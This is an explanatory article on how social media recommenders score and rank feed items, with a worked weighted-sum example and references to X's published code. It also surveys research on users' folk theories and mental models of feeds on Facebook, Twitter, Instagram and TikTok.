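# How ordinary users understand and try to steer the algorithms that choose what they see

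## How a feed is put together and which parts its users can see

Social media, video and music services hold far more material than anyone could look through, and most use a recommender to choose what to show. A recommender is a system that predicts how a person will respond to items such as posts, videos or songs, and uses those predictions to choose and order them. The resulting stream is that person's feed. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and Spotify all use recommenders.

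Companies tell their users little about how their services choose what to show, and a person can scroll for a long time without realising that anything is left out. Those who do notice form their own explanations and act on them. They like, skip, hide and search to influence what they see next, and some keep several accounts. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people understand and use computer systems, have collected these explanations and tested some of them. To judge whether an explanation is right or a tactic sensible, readers need to know roughly how a service gets from the pool of available items to what appears on the screen.

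### From the pool to the screen

Software and human moderators first remove items that break the service's rules, which can still leave millions. Making a careful prediction about every item for every person would take too much computing, so a quick first pass picks out candidates. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) puts the usual shortlist at about 500 items. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that X (formerly Twitter) published in 2025 and found a longer shortlist of some 1,700 posts for each visit to the main feed, For You. Some of these posts come from accounts the person follows and the rest from other accounts.

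The guide to the code X released in May describes how the system finds candidates among strangers' posts (X, 2026). One neural network turns a user's profile and history into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for every post. For each post, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals become candidates.

A slower model then evaluates each candidate. X uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Its main input is the person's past engagement, meaning recorded responses such as likes, comments, shares and watch time. For each post, it estimates the probability of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, dwelling on the post, muting, blocking and reporting. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a commentary on the later code released in August 2026, counts about sixty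 predictions per post. The model compares each post with the person's history but not with the other candidates, so those candidates affect the post's place in the feed but not its predictions.

A formula combines the predictions into one score per item, and the system sorts items by score, with some filtering and adjustment before and after. Before scoring, X removes duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or with muted keywords. After scoring, it lowers the scores of posts from authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, and finally checks for spam and violence. *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system* describes a similar process. If several top-ranked videos are too similar, for instance because they use the same sound, TikTok replaces some of them. It also excludes all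 videos from accounts of under-16s, regardless of score.

The system records what the person does next and uses it in the next round of predictions. It also uses other people's behaviour. In TikTok's own example, if someone who has engaged with two of the same videos as you also engages with a third, the system may predict that you will like the third. People cannot respond to items they are never shown, so recommenders also include material that does not follow from a person's known interests, to find out whether the person likes it. Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, estimated from viewing histories donated by 347 TikTok users that between 30% and 50% of the first thousand videos drew on interests the person had already shown. The estimate could be too high or too low because it relies on traces such as shared hashtags. Hashtags can match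 by accident, and TikTok can match two videos on something that no hashtag records.

### The score

The usual formula is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

The weights express how much the company values each action. Suppose that an invented service gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 10 and watching to the end 2, and that two items compete for the top of someone's feed. (For the photo, "watching to the end" stands for a long look.)

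| Item | Like (×1) | Comment (×10) | Watch to end (×2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.90 |
| A quarrelsome video | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.05 + 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.65 |

The video ranks higher, although the person is six times as likely to like the photo. Halving the weight of a comment narrows the gap, but the video still leads with 1.25 to the photo's 0.80. If the service also predicted a 5% chance that the person would press "Not interested" on the video, and gave that action a weight of −20, this penalty would lower the video's original score by 1 point to 0.65 and put the photo first.

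X is the best place to check this against a working system, because it publishes its ranking code. Since August 2026 it has also published the weights, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Peter Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the early December 2026 release, gives a like a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" a weight of −55.72, so a 1% chance of "not interested" cancels a 79% chance of a like. The "not interested" weight was −43.2 in August, and Mick lists four increases in the penalty since then.

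The form of the calculation has changed less. In the guide from May 2026, the final score is calculated by multiplying the probability of each action by its weight and adding the results. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, find the same formula in the code of March 2023, with weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. At that time, one predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes. In August 2026, X published a reply weight of 5. TikTok confirms that it combines predictions of actions such as liking, sharing, commenting and skipping into an overall score, but its description doesn't include the weights or specify that the score is a sum.

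These weights multiply predictions made before a person has seen the item. A tap matters afterwards, as evidence for later predictions. People who read about the weights easily mistake them for points that each tap awards to a post.

Because the terms are added up, a high prediction for one action can make up for a low prediction for any other. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility. They simulated X's 2023 ranking, using posts about the 2024 US election, to find out why posts linking to unreliable sources do well. Changing the weights barely reduced those posts' advantage and sometimes increased it. The advantage did shrink when they added a threshold, so that a post got its full score only if the system expected enough replies and quotations. Li and Gao count these as thoughtful responses because they take effort to write. That description seems generous, since an angry reply takes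 effort too, and the quarrelsome video above, with its high chance of comments, might well clear such a threshold.

Real formulas also include terms unrelated to the viewer's reaction. In a simplified example that Brown reproduces, a share has a weight of 10 and a comment 3, while the probability that an item is clickbait has a weight of −10 and the probability that it is low-quality news −7. Most of the sum still consists of guesses about behaviour. A score measures how much weighted reaction the system expects, and people react to many things they would rather not have seen. As the invented example shows, a higher score is therefore not necessarily "a closer match to your preferences", which is how TikTok describes it.

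### Explicit and implicit signals

The system bases its predictions on two kinds of signals. An explicit signal is an action the service offers for stating a preference, such as a like, a follow or a press of "Not interested". An implicit signal is behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as watching to the end or skipping. A common implicit signal is dwell time, which is how long a person stays on an item.

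Services differ in how much they rely on each. On older social networks, newcomers began by choosing friends or accounts to follow. TikTok begins by making inferences from how long someone watches particular videos, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026). It also asks new users about their interests, and TikTok (2023) describes their answers as the starting point. But the researchers were able to skip the question when they set up their test accounts, and the feed still ran. Tech Brew's *TikTok tells us more about "the algorithm"* (2020) reports that when TikTok first explained its system that year, it listed a mixture of strong signals, which were watching a video from beginning to end, sharing it, and following its creator.

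Evidence is mixed on whether likes and follows affect recommendations more than watch time does. Vombatkere and colleagues found that liking and following were the main drivers of personalization in the histories users donated to their study. They also describe a Wall Street Journal investigation, run with more than 100 automated accounts, in which watch time alone strongly affected what TikTok recommended. Both results can be true, because an account that never likes or follows anything gives the system little except watch time to use.

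The important difference for users is that they can choose not to press a button, but they can't look at a feed without spending some time on each item, and a quick swipe is a signal just as a long look is. Implicit signals are also harder to interpret. Someone may watch a video to the end out of pleasure, disgust or disbelief, or because the phone was lying on the table. Comments fit neither definition well, because people write them deliberately but usually to tell somebody something rather than to influence their feed, and the recommender still records them.

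### What the screen shows

A user sees the items the algorithm selected, in ranked order, with like and comment counts and some buttons. The TikTok app shortens these counts, and Kaplan and colleagues had to intercept the traffic between the app and TikTok's servers to collect basic facts such as each video's length and number of plays. The "Not interested" button sits behind the share menu or a long press on the video, where many people may never find it. The counts can also mislead, because they record how other people have responded so far, whereas the ranking depends on how this user is likely to respond.

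Users cannot see the weights, the predictions, the rejected candidates or anyone else's feed. The missing candidates are probably the biggest obstacle to working out what the system is doing. If a friend's posts stop appearing, the friend may have stopped posting, or the posts may have missed the first shortlist, been removed by a filter, or scored a little too low. The user's feed looks the same in each case. Without other people's feeds for comparison, a user also cannot easily tell whether the system made a choice for them in particular or for everybody.

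Besides publishing the weights, X now offers an "Under the Hood" page, where people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing whether X has put any labels on their account or posts. This helps them as authors, but the report that Slashdot reproduces mentions nothing similar for the predictions behind the feed they read.

The code X has published is incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer studied the 2025 release, about 615,000 lines of code, by starting from the finished timeline and tracing each decision back to its source. At 13 points they reached a model, service, list or value that X had not released, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. One typical line multiplies the score of posts from strangers by 0.75, unless X has set another number elsewhere. The August 2026 release supplied many missing values, though in December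 Mick still found a switch missing from the public code. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

### Mental models and folk theories

Because so much of a feed is hidden, users have to guess at the rest, and researchers describe the result with two terms. The first, a mental model, is a person's internal picture of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. It doesn't have to resemble the system's actual workings. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, whose controls people can use without understanding its cooling cycle. A mental model does have to let people answer what-if questions, such as what they will see more of if they watch a video to the end. Someone who expects one argument in the comments to bring more arguments has a usable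 mental model of a feed like the invented one above, even if they have never heard of weights.

A folk theory is an informal, often partial belief about how a system works and why, learned from experience or from other people. An example is "They push quarrels because angry people stay longer." A folk theory is broader than a mental model because it includes the company's motives, but it may be less useful for predicting which of two videos will come first. "Folk" refers to where the belief comes from and does not imply that it is false. A person can hold both a folk theory and a mental model, and the first may well contain the second. Popowski and colleagues suggest that people fall back on folk theories when a system is too complex for them to form a mental model that predicts it.

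The two ideas have also led to different kinds of research. Researchers who study mental models tend to measure them, for instance by showing people two new posts and asking which the algorithm would rank higher. Those who study folk theories mostly ask people what they believe and how those beliefs affect their lives, and care less about whether the beliefs are correct. A ranking test can reveal a wrong prediction about quarrelsome videos, but not the company's reason for giving comments a weight of 10.

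## How people notice the selection and form theories about it

Users can form theories about how Facebook picks posts only once they realise that it picks them, and in the mid-2010s many had not. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, nearly all of them daily Facebook users. The feed then consisted mainly of posts from friends and followed pages, but Facebook left many such posts out. The researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a post with all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered anything and expected to see Sarah's post. They thought that when they missed a friend's post, it was because they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

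The researchers then revealed the filter with FeedVis, a tool they had built for the study. It collected up to a week of posts from a participant's friends and listed them all in one column. A second column held only the posts Facebook had put in the feed. Another screen grouped friends by how many of their posts appeared in the feed: almost none, about half, or almost all.

Fifteen of the people who had not known about the filter were very surprised at how much longer the full column was. Eleven realized they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven of them had assumed that the friends never posted, and a few thought a friend had left Facebook. Others believed that a friend had chosen not to share posts with them because they weren't close enough, and the paper takes its title from one of these participants. Eslami and colleagues also cite earlier research on people who blocked new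 mothers for posting too many baby pictures, when the pictures kept appearing because they were popular with other users. In all these cases, people attributed the effects of a ranking to someone they knew.

Many participants were angry at first, especially when the hidden posts came from family or close friends. When allowed to rearrange the results, they moved 43% of their friends to a different group but only 17% of the posts they were asked to judge. More than half came to appreciate the filter during the session, once they saw that it had removed many birthday greetings and comments between other people.

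### How some participants already knew

Fifteen participants had known about the filter before the study. Twelve had compared how often different friends appeared. One had about 900 friends and felt that only 30 or so ever turned up. Most had also noticed that liking a friend's posts or visiting the friend's page brought more posts from that person. Seven had reasoned from quantity: Facebook held too much material to show everything, so something had to be choosing. Only three had learned of the filter from other people or the news. (Some gave more than one route.)

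Whether people knew about the filter depended more on what they did on Facebook than on how long they had been there. Those who knew visited 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the rest, though a few very heavy users probably raise the first average. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew, because Facebook gave them figures on how many people each post reached. None of the six who had never used the feed's settings knew. Years of membership, number of friends and the share of posts that Facebook hid made no noticeable difference.

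Eslami and colleagues conclude that people must actively engage with a filtered feed, not just see it, to learn that it is filtered. The comparison of the two groups can't establish this, because people who already suspect a filter have good reason to look for the settings. The researchers call for an experiment with a control group.

The researchers emailed the participants again two to six months later, and 30 replied. Twenty-one said they had begun trying to change what Facebook showed them, mainly through the settings or by treating friends' posts differently. Some now liked more posts to keep seeing a friend's posts, while others liked fewer because they had realised that likes had consequences. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One woman had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. These results are self-reported,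 and participants who had found the session interesting may have been more likely to reply.

### Awareness today

The 62.5% figure is out of date, and it was never precise. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. In Britain, *Adults media use and attitudes report 2025* (2025), from the communications regulator Ofcom, records a rise in awareness of recommendation algorithms to 85%. However, the Lisbon Council's *Attitudes towards social media algorithms* reports that 42% of respondents to a Euroconsumers survey of 3,351 people in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain said they did not notice that algorithms were shaping their feeds.

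Both results may be right, since a person can know that a service uses algorithms and never think about them while scrolling. Neither is directly comparable with the 2015 result, because a survey question that mentions algorithms reveals to respondents that algorithms exist, and the question about Sarah did not. Awareness has very likely grown, but perhaps by less than the figures suggest.

People can also know that a filter exists without understanding how it works. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, reported in Meyer's *As Facebook Explains Itself to Congress* (2018), 53% of adult Facebook users in the United States said they did not understand well why certain posts appeared in their feed. In *Forced Feed* (2026), a survey of 2,000 people in Britain aged 16 and over by the charity Cybersmile, 40% said they did not understand social media algorithms.

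But people are poor judges of their own understanding. *Confident kids, cautious elders* (Chung, 2026) reports a survey of 1,205 American adults that asked people to rate their understanding and also measured what they knew about filtering, automated decisions, the use of personal data and bias. Younger people rated themselves significantly higher than older people, but measured awareness was about the same at every age. The more platforms people used each day, the more their confidence exceeded their knowledge. Chung argues that people mistake familiarity for understanding. This fits the data, although a survey taken at one moment cannot prove it. It also fits the finding that Eslami's participants had learned nothing about the filter from years on Facebook. Figures such as Pew's and Cybersmile's may therefore reflect confidence more than knowledge.

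### What people build their theories from

Once people know that something selects posts, they look for an explanation. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) traced where these explanations come from. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, mostly students at a university in the American Midwest, about Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. The questions were about who would see the participants' own posts, which depends on the same ranking that selects what participants see. The interviewer wrote each factor a participant mentioned on a card, and the participant arranged the cards to show how they thought the service worked. The interviewer then offered cards with factors from earlier research, such as location or time of posting, and the participant could revise the arrangement.

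Twenty-five participants (about 89%) drew on their own experience of the service. One saw nothing but weightlifting videos on Instagram's Explore page. This participant's brother, who liked cat pictures, saw cats but was puzzled to see wrestling too. The participant attributed the wrestling to an old like on a post featuring the wrestler John Cena. People also reasoned from what was missing. An exchange student from Singapore noticed that Instagram did not favour posts from friends in the United States, and concluded that location didn't count. Another participant saw that Facebook had a button for hiding similar content and decided that the content of a post must be a key factor. That is a sensible guess, but users can't tell from the button how much weight Facebook gives to content.

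Half of the participants combined their own experience with information from friends, partners, magazines or the companies' help pages. Many then filled the gaps by guessing at the companies' motives. One reasoned that Instagram must put celebrities and verified accounts at the top because they bring in money.

People can keep believing a wrong theory if acting on it seems to work. A student from India noticed that Instagram's search results seemed to depend on hashtags, began adding them to posts, and got more attention from friends at home. The student then believed that who saw a post depended mainly on its hashtags. The hashtags may have helped, but nobody checked what else had changed, and the student had no reason to look further.

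DeVito and colleagues also found that the people who relied only on their own experience all had above-average internet skills, while those who relied only on others had below-average skills. But by the study's percentages, only about three people relied on others alone, which is too few to support a general claim.

The researchers judged 17 of the 28 theories to be flexible. One participant tripled the number of factors in their theory when shown the extra cards, and another, who had presented a theory as fact, called it a guess when questioned. Eight people defended their original theories, and they tended to trust their own observations. The researchers take the overall flexibility as a sign that most folk theories are open to revision. That may be right, but an interviewer who hands someone a card marked "location" is suggesting a factor, even after explaining that there are no right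 answers, and some participants may have worked out much of their theory during the interview. Interviews are good for learning how people reason and how one person got from an observation to a belief, but they can't establish how common a belief is, and they depend on people remembering correctly where they got it.

### Algorithmic gossip

As a teenager, one participant noticed that a friend's comment on a post could make that post appear in the feed. The participant's boyfriend later said that Facebook filtered posts by how often people liked each other's posts, which he had learned from a post on Reddit, a discussion site. The participant took his remark as confirmation.

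Ordinary users pass theories to one another in this way, and people who earn money from what they post do so more intensively. Sophie Bishop, a media scholar who studied beauty video makers on YouTube, called this exchange algorithmic gossip. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) collects similar cases from other research. Instagram influencers work together to identify coming changes to the feed and prepare for them. Airbnb hosts use advice from forums and the company's documentation to reword and refresh their listings so that they rise in the search results. Sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, trade advice on how to stay high in its search results. Ordinary users also act on such theories. Eslami and colleagues mention teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed that Facebook ranked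 posts with commercial words higher.

Gossip of this kind can be accurate, and a group can compare many accounts, which a single user cannot. But people can mistake repetition for evidence. If ten forum members got a theory from the same Reddit post, a newcomer who asks them may think they each reached it independently.

### When the service changes

In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon order posts by relevance to each user instead of showing the newest first. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. For *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz collected 102,827 English-language tweets with this hashtag, classified about 10,000 by hand and trained software to classify the rest. Of the tweets classified by hand, 68% were negative and fewer than 1% were positive.

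Only 23% of those tweets contained any theory about the algorithm, and more than two-thirds of the theories were vague. People predicted that the algorithm would do something bad, end chronological order, or turn Twitter into Facebook. In the remaining theories, people expected it to select tweets based on popularity, Twitter's own interests, or a guess at what the user wanted. Nobody had seen the new feed, so people argued from what they used Twitter for, such as live sports commentary or earthquake news, and from what they disliked elsewhere. Tweets with more specific theories also tended to contain more specific complaints. The researchers leave open which came first, since a theory may shape a complaint, or people may find a theory to justify a complaint they already have. At the time, Twitter added only small features to promote relevant tweets. X now ranks its main feed by predicted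 reactions, so the change the protesters feared did eventually happen.

These theories were much cruder than those Facebook users had given researchers in interviews, including the ten that Eslami and other researchers described in 2016. DeVito and colleagues suggest that people actively work out causes when interviewed, while their spontaneous tweets reflect the looser ideas they already hold. Twitter's 140-character limit at the time probably also made the theories cruder.

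The count also depends on what qualifies as a theory. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) lists four definitions that researchers in this field use. One, from anthropology, requires a causal explanation. The definition in the #RIPTwitter study also covers opinions about a system's possible consequences, so the tweet that gave that study its title counts as a folk theory, though it probably would not under the anthropological definition.

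DeVito's 2021 paper opens with an invented example of someone coping with a change that no one announced. A woman posts on Facebook about queer life and wants to hide these posts from her intolerant family. She fills the posts with tags and keywords, expecting Facebook to show them only to people with matching interests. This works for a month, until Facebook changes something and she has to find out what her theory got wrong.

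To study people with similar concerns, DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ people in the United States for seven weeks in the summer of 2019, leaving out influencers and anyone who hoped to become one. Each week they did a different task, such as drawing how a post gets from its author to the people who see it, or listing changes they had noticed over the past four years. All 25 knew that something automatic was at work. DeVito sorted their theories into four levels of complexity, each of which includes the ones before it:

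| Level | What the person believes | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Basic awareness | Something automatic affects the feed | "internet magic" |
| Causal powers | It has a particular effect | It decides which posts friends see, and in what order |
| Mechanistic fragments | It weighs several factors | Comments and the type of content both count |
| Mechanistic ordering | The factors combine in a definite way | A post that many people like goes to the top of the feed, and any other post goes to a niche audience |

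The levels measure detail, not accuracy. The if-then rule in the bottom row is the most elaborate of the four examples, but it doesn't match X's published formula, which adds up weighted predictions.

Every participant had noticed changes to the interface, such as new buttons or longer tweets. All but three had also noticed a change in how a service selected or distributed posts, though they usually described it without mentioning an algorithm. People with simpler theories tended to notice changes in the content they saw. Those with more detailed theories paid more attention to the reactions their own posts received, and more often heard about changes from friends and the news.

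Many participants confused changes to the algorithm with changes to the interface. When DeVito asked specifically about algorithmic changes, slightly under half of the answers concerned the interface. A redesign is hard to miss, while a new weight in the algorithm changes only which posts appear. As X's penalty for "not interested" rose, users who did not read its published code could notice the change only through their feeds.

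One participant was getting fewer reactions and comments than five years earlier and wondered why: "Algorithm must have changed or my friends don't get on as much?" Before trying FeedVis, most of its users had only the second kind of explanation, based on what their friends were doing. DeVito counted reports like this participant's as noticed changes whether or not the service had changed, reasoning that people adapt to what they perceive. DeVito's study can therefore describe how people come to suspect a change, but not how often they are right.

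## What people believe their feeds are doing

Many later studies start from a list of ten beliefs that Eslami and six co-authors published in *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016). They interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after a session with FeedVis, the tool that set a person's feed beside everything their friends had posted. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* lists all ten with participants' explanations.

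| Theory | What people believe | Sensible response (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see | Like and comment on the friends you want to see |
| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people | Ask friends to like your posts |
| Format | Some kinds of post reach more people, such as plain text | Post in the favoured format |
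| Narcissus | You see more from people who are like you | Join groups your friends belong to |
| Original content | A photo you upload travels further than one you share from another page | Upload instead of resharing |
| Control panel | What you hide stops appearing | Use the hide button and the settings |
| Loud and quiet friends | How often people post matters, or one person could bury everyone else | Space out your own posts |
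| Eye of Providence | Facebook sees everything and nobody can understand it | Reveal less, or do nothing |
| Fresh blood | New friends get extra space | Wait for it to wear off |
| Randomness | Facebook shows a random share of each friend's posts | Visit the friend's page |

Several of these beliefs are more useful to someone posting than to someone reading, and others concern things a user can't change, such as how recently a friendship began. When the researchers asked participants how they would get particular results from the feed, they used only the personal engagement and control panel theories. Eight of the 40 couldn't think of any way to do it. One woman who couldn't say how she would make a cousin's story appear told the researchers, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

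The two theories that people did use can conflict. One participant usually hid posts after liking them, because liking something didn't mean wanting to hear about it all the time. This participant meant the like for the friend and hid the post as a message to Facebook. Someone who believes only in the personal engagement theory would have to choose between being friendly and keeping the feed clear.

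A belief can be wrong and still be useful. Quartz describes a 1986 study by Willett Kempton of how people think about home thermostats. Some people think the thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a temperature, which is closer to the truth. Others think of it as a valve and turn it further to make more heat flow, yet in some cases they got better results, including lower energy use. The comparison with feeds is limited, because people can soon tell whether a room has warmed, whereas a feed may change for reasons unrelated to anything the user did.

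### What the seams changed

The researchers called FeedVis a "seamful" design because it showed seams, which are visible hints of what an automated system is doing. Most services hide their seams to make the service effortless to use. Participants who saw them could quickly develop theories about how the feed worked, even if they had not known an hour earlier that an algorithm was involved, and they based their plans on those theories.

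According to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios* (2017), notes taken during a talk by one of the researchers, some participants realised that friends had not been ignoring their posts, because Facebook had never shown those friends the posts. Others formed a new theory that Facebook was wisely removing whatever was uninteresting. The note-taker warns that the notes are unreliable.

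That last theory may be wrong. FeedVis showed people what Facebook had left out but not why, so anyone looking at a column of missing birthday greetings had to guess the reason. The seams gave people better evidence of the filter's results, but they could still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems*, Eslami's dissertation (Eslamimehdiabadi, 2019), argues that seams give people a more informed and engaging way to use the system, which is a more modest claim than that people end up with the right theory.

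### Assistant, observer or black box

Most of the ten theories are about what goes into the ranking. The #RIPTwitter study calls such beliefs "operational" and broader ideas about an algorithm's effects "abstract". People also hold many abstract beliefs, which have been studied in larger samples.

French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, used metaphors to study people's beliefs about their feeds. They first surveyed 3,375 people to collect metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and for Twitter. They then surveyed 1,547 people and grouped the metaphors using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to go together. They repeated the analysis in a third survey of 1,597 people. They found four theories for both services: the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box.

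Someone who thinks of the feed as an assistant has a reason to keep it informed by liking and hiding posts, while someone who thinks of it as an unwanted observer has a reason to give it as little information as possible. Someone who thinks the platform is transparent may see nothing to correct, and someone who sees it as a black box has no obvious way to influence it except using the service less. French and Hancock's samples are far larger than those of the interview studies, but people who share a metaphor, such as the black box, can still disagree about details such as whether likes matter.

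*Folk theories of algorithms* (Ytre-Arne and Moe, 2020) identifies five theories in a representative 2019 survey that let Norwegians answer in their own words. The theories concern algorithms in the media generally, not only in social feeds. Respondents saw algorithms as confining (they narrow what people see), practical, reductive (they simplify who people are), intangible, or exploitative. Someone who finds algorithms practical can leave the feed alone. Someone who finds them confining has a reason to look for material elsewhere, and someone who finds them exploitative has a reason to hold back data or support regulation.

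Other researchers had described people as resigned to having their data collected. Ytre-Arne and Moe found irritation instead, which they think has a small but significant potential to lead to political action. Unlike resignation, irritation gives people a reason to change their settings. But the survey recorded what people felt, and irritated people often do nothing about it.

To find out how common such theories are, researchers in Germany worked in two stages. They first interviewed 30 internet users and found five theories:

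- Algorithms serve the company's economic interests.
- They respond to the user's own interactions.
- They favour what is popular.
- They put people into categories.
- They "think", in the sense that algorithms on different services are connected and communicate with one another.

They then turned the interviewees' explanations into 19 statements and asked 331 people, chosen to match the German population in age, gender and education, whether they agreed with them. The first four theories were common in this wider group, but the idea of communicating algorithms was not. The researchers suggest this is because the idea rests on inaccurate assumptions about what algorithms can do. That can't be the whole explanation, because people believe many inaccurate things. Agreeing with a statement is also easier than coming up with an explanation, so a person who would never have thought of categories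 may still agree that algorithms sort people into them.

Some of these theories give users more practical guidance than others. People who believe their feed responds to their own interactions can try to steer it by watching and liking selectively. The belief that economic motives shape the feed is probably just as reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone decide which video to skip.

### The feed as a mirror

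On TikTok, where the main feed shows mostly strangers' videos, many people see their recommendations as a description of themselves. *The Algorithmic Crystal* (Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews conducted in 2021 with 24 TikTok users at three Californian colleges and universities. The interviewers asked, among other things, what the algorithm would be like if it were a person. Most participants, especially the heavy users, believed that the algorithm learned who they were from their behaviour.

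Participants judged TikTok's picture of them by how many different sides of them it showed. One woman was happy that her page mixed education, pets, theatre, horse videos and a particular style of humour. Very precise recommendations about a single interest were not enough, because they made a person seem to have no others. Participants also expected the picture to change as they did. The researchers chose the crystal as their metaphor because it has many faces and keeps growing, and because its refracted light stands for the parts of themselves that people recognised in strangers.

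People who think of a feed this way want it to match their idea of who they are. They believe they can correct it by acting like that person, which is personal engagement with a different aim. A user might skip a video they would have enjoyed because they don't want to be the sort of person who gets such videos. Lee and colleagues' participants were active users taking part for course credit, so the sample didn't include people who had given up on TikTok because its feed didn't match how they saw themselves.

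Other groups are less pleased with what they see. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults compared an engagement-maximizing news feed with feeds that participants had curated. Some thought the first reduced people to narrow profiles based on a few interactions. One said that users "are no longer themselves; they're literally their news feed", and found it hard to separate personal beliefs from those the algorithm had reinforced. In this view, the person comes to resemble the feed, which reverses the mirror theory. If a feed misrepresents someone, giving it more signals might improve it, but if it is changing the person, the safer course is to look at it less or read elsewhere.

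*We're not all construction workers* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 Latinx TikTok users and survey answers from 59. These users worked to build feeds that reflected their identity positively, but still found videos with stereotypes, violence and assumptions about language. The paper's subtitle calls this "algorithmic compression". A user who wants Latinx videos may get videos of construction workers, and liking more Latinx videos may not help if the system treats the two as the same interest.

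### The feed as a strainer

Some users believe that the algorithm recognises who people are and suppresses material connected with marginalised identities. Karizat and colleagues interviewed 15 TikTok users in the United States for *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021), and named this belief the Identity Strainer Theory. The identities participants thought were suppressed related to race and ethnicity, body size and appearance, disability, class, LGBTQ identity, and political and social justice groups. The researchers use "algorithmic privilege" for the position of people whose identities the algorithm favours, and "algorithmic representational harm" for the harm to everyone else, who become invisible on the service.

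Under the personal engagement theory, liking something brings you more of it. People who believe in a strainer also have a reason to act on behalf of others, since a like may help a suppressed author reach an audience. Participants in Karizat and colleagues' study responded both individually and together, and some changed how they presented themselves. Authors who believe in a strainer may also suspect a shadowban when one of their posts does badly.

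*Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* reports on interviews with Black femme creators on TikTok. These creators felt that the platform placed them in a few controlling narratives about Black women. On this view, the system can show a group freely and still misrepresent it, so counting how often the group appears would not measure what they object to.

Other studies have found similar beliefs. In *Training the algorithm*, Hockin-Boyers, Vertinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 32 Chinese Canadian women to spend a week forwarding Instagram health and fitness posts that provoked a good or bad reaction, then interviewed them about the posts. The women were very aware of racial bias in what Instagram recommended, and tried to train it to show a wider range of bodies. Participants in *From filters to fairness* felt that lighter and filtered faces dominated their TikTok feeds, though the paper states that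 its interviews cannot verify what the algorithm does.

Their caution applies to this whole group of studies. A feed full of light-skinned faces could result from a rule or model that penalises darker ones, from what people post, or from predictions the system has learned from viewers who prefer lighter faces. In the last case, dark-skinned creators would lose reach even if nobody at the company intended it. The explanations differ mainly in what would help. Liking more videos by dark-skinned creators might shift the learned predictions, but it wouldn't remove a rule. The strainer theory therefore describes who loses out better than it explains how, and users can seldom see enough to tell which explanation is right.

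### Moods, secrets and motives

For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), Milton, Runningen and colleagues held seven workshops in 2024 with 21 people who had anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, some of them self-diagnosed. In groups of two to four, participants sorted their experiences of feeds on a board by how often each happened and whether they liked its effect on their well-being. They then designed a service that would suit them better. The researchers found four theories in what people said.

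The theory of emotional mismatch is that the algorithm treats all material as emotionally equal. One participant often saw a "heavy video" about mental health when they opened an app, and it affected their mood for the whole day. Participants wanted some control over when they saw such videos, but they did not want them all removed, because other people's accounts of illness could be comforting at the right moment. Users can't express that preference with an ordinary like, so those who believe this theory can do little except choose when to open the app.

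According to the theory of algorithmic leakage, a feed reveals private information about its user. Anyone who glances at your phone and sees videos about depression can guess what you have been watching. Participants also thought that searching for symptoms on other sites had affected their feeds. The obvious response is to be careful about what you watch and search for, and about who can see your screen. This caution is a disadvantage for people who, as Milton and colleagues point out, may rely on social media for support they can't easily find elsewhere.

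The other two theories concern exploitation. The theory of corporate intentions is that companies knowingly make their feeds addictive to earn money, while the theory of engagement abuse is that the system uses every interaction for that purpose. The first theory noticeably affected participants' behaviour. They distrusted messages from a service telling them to take a break, and one found them "very patronizing because it was from the platform". Another found similar messages helpful when they came from creators. Such reminders may therefore have little effect on the users who most distrust the company sending them.

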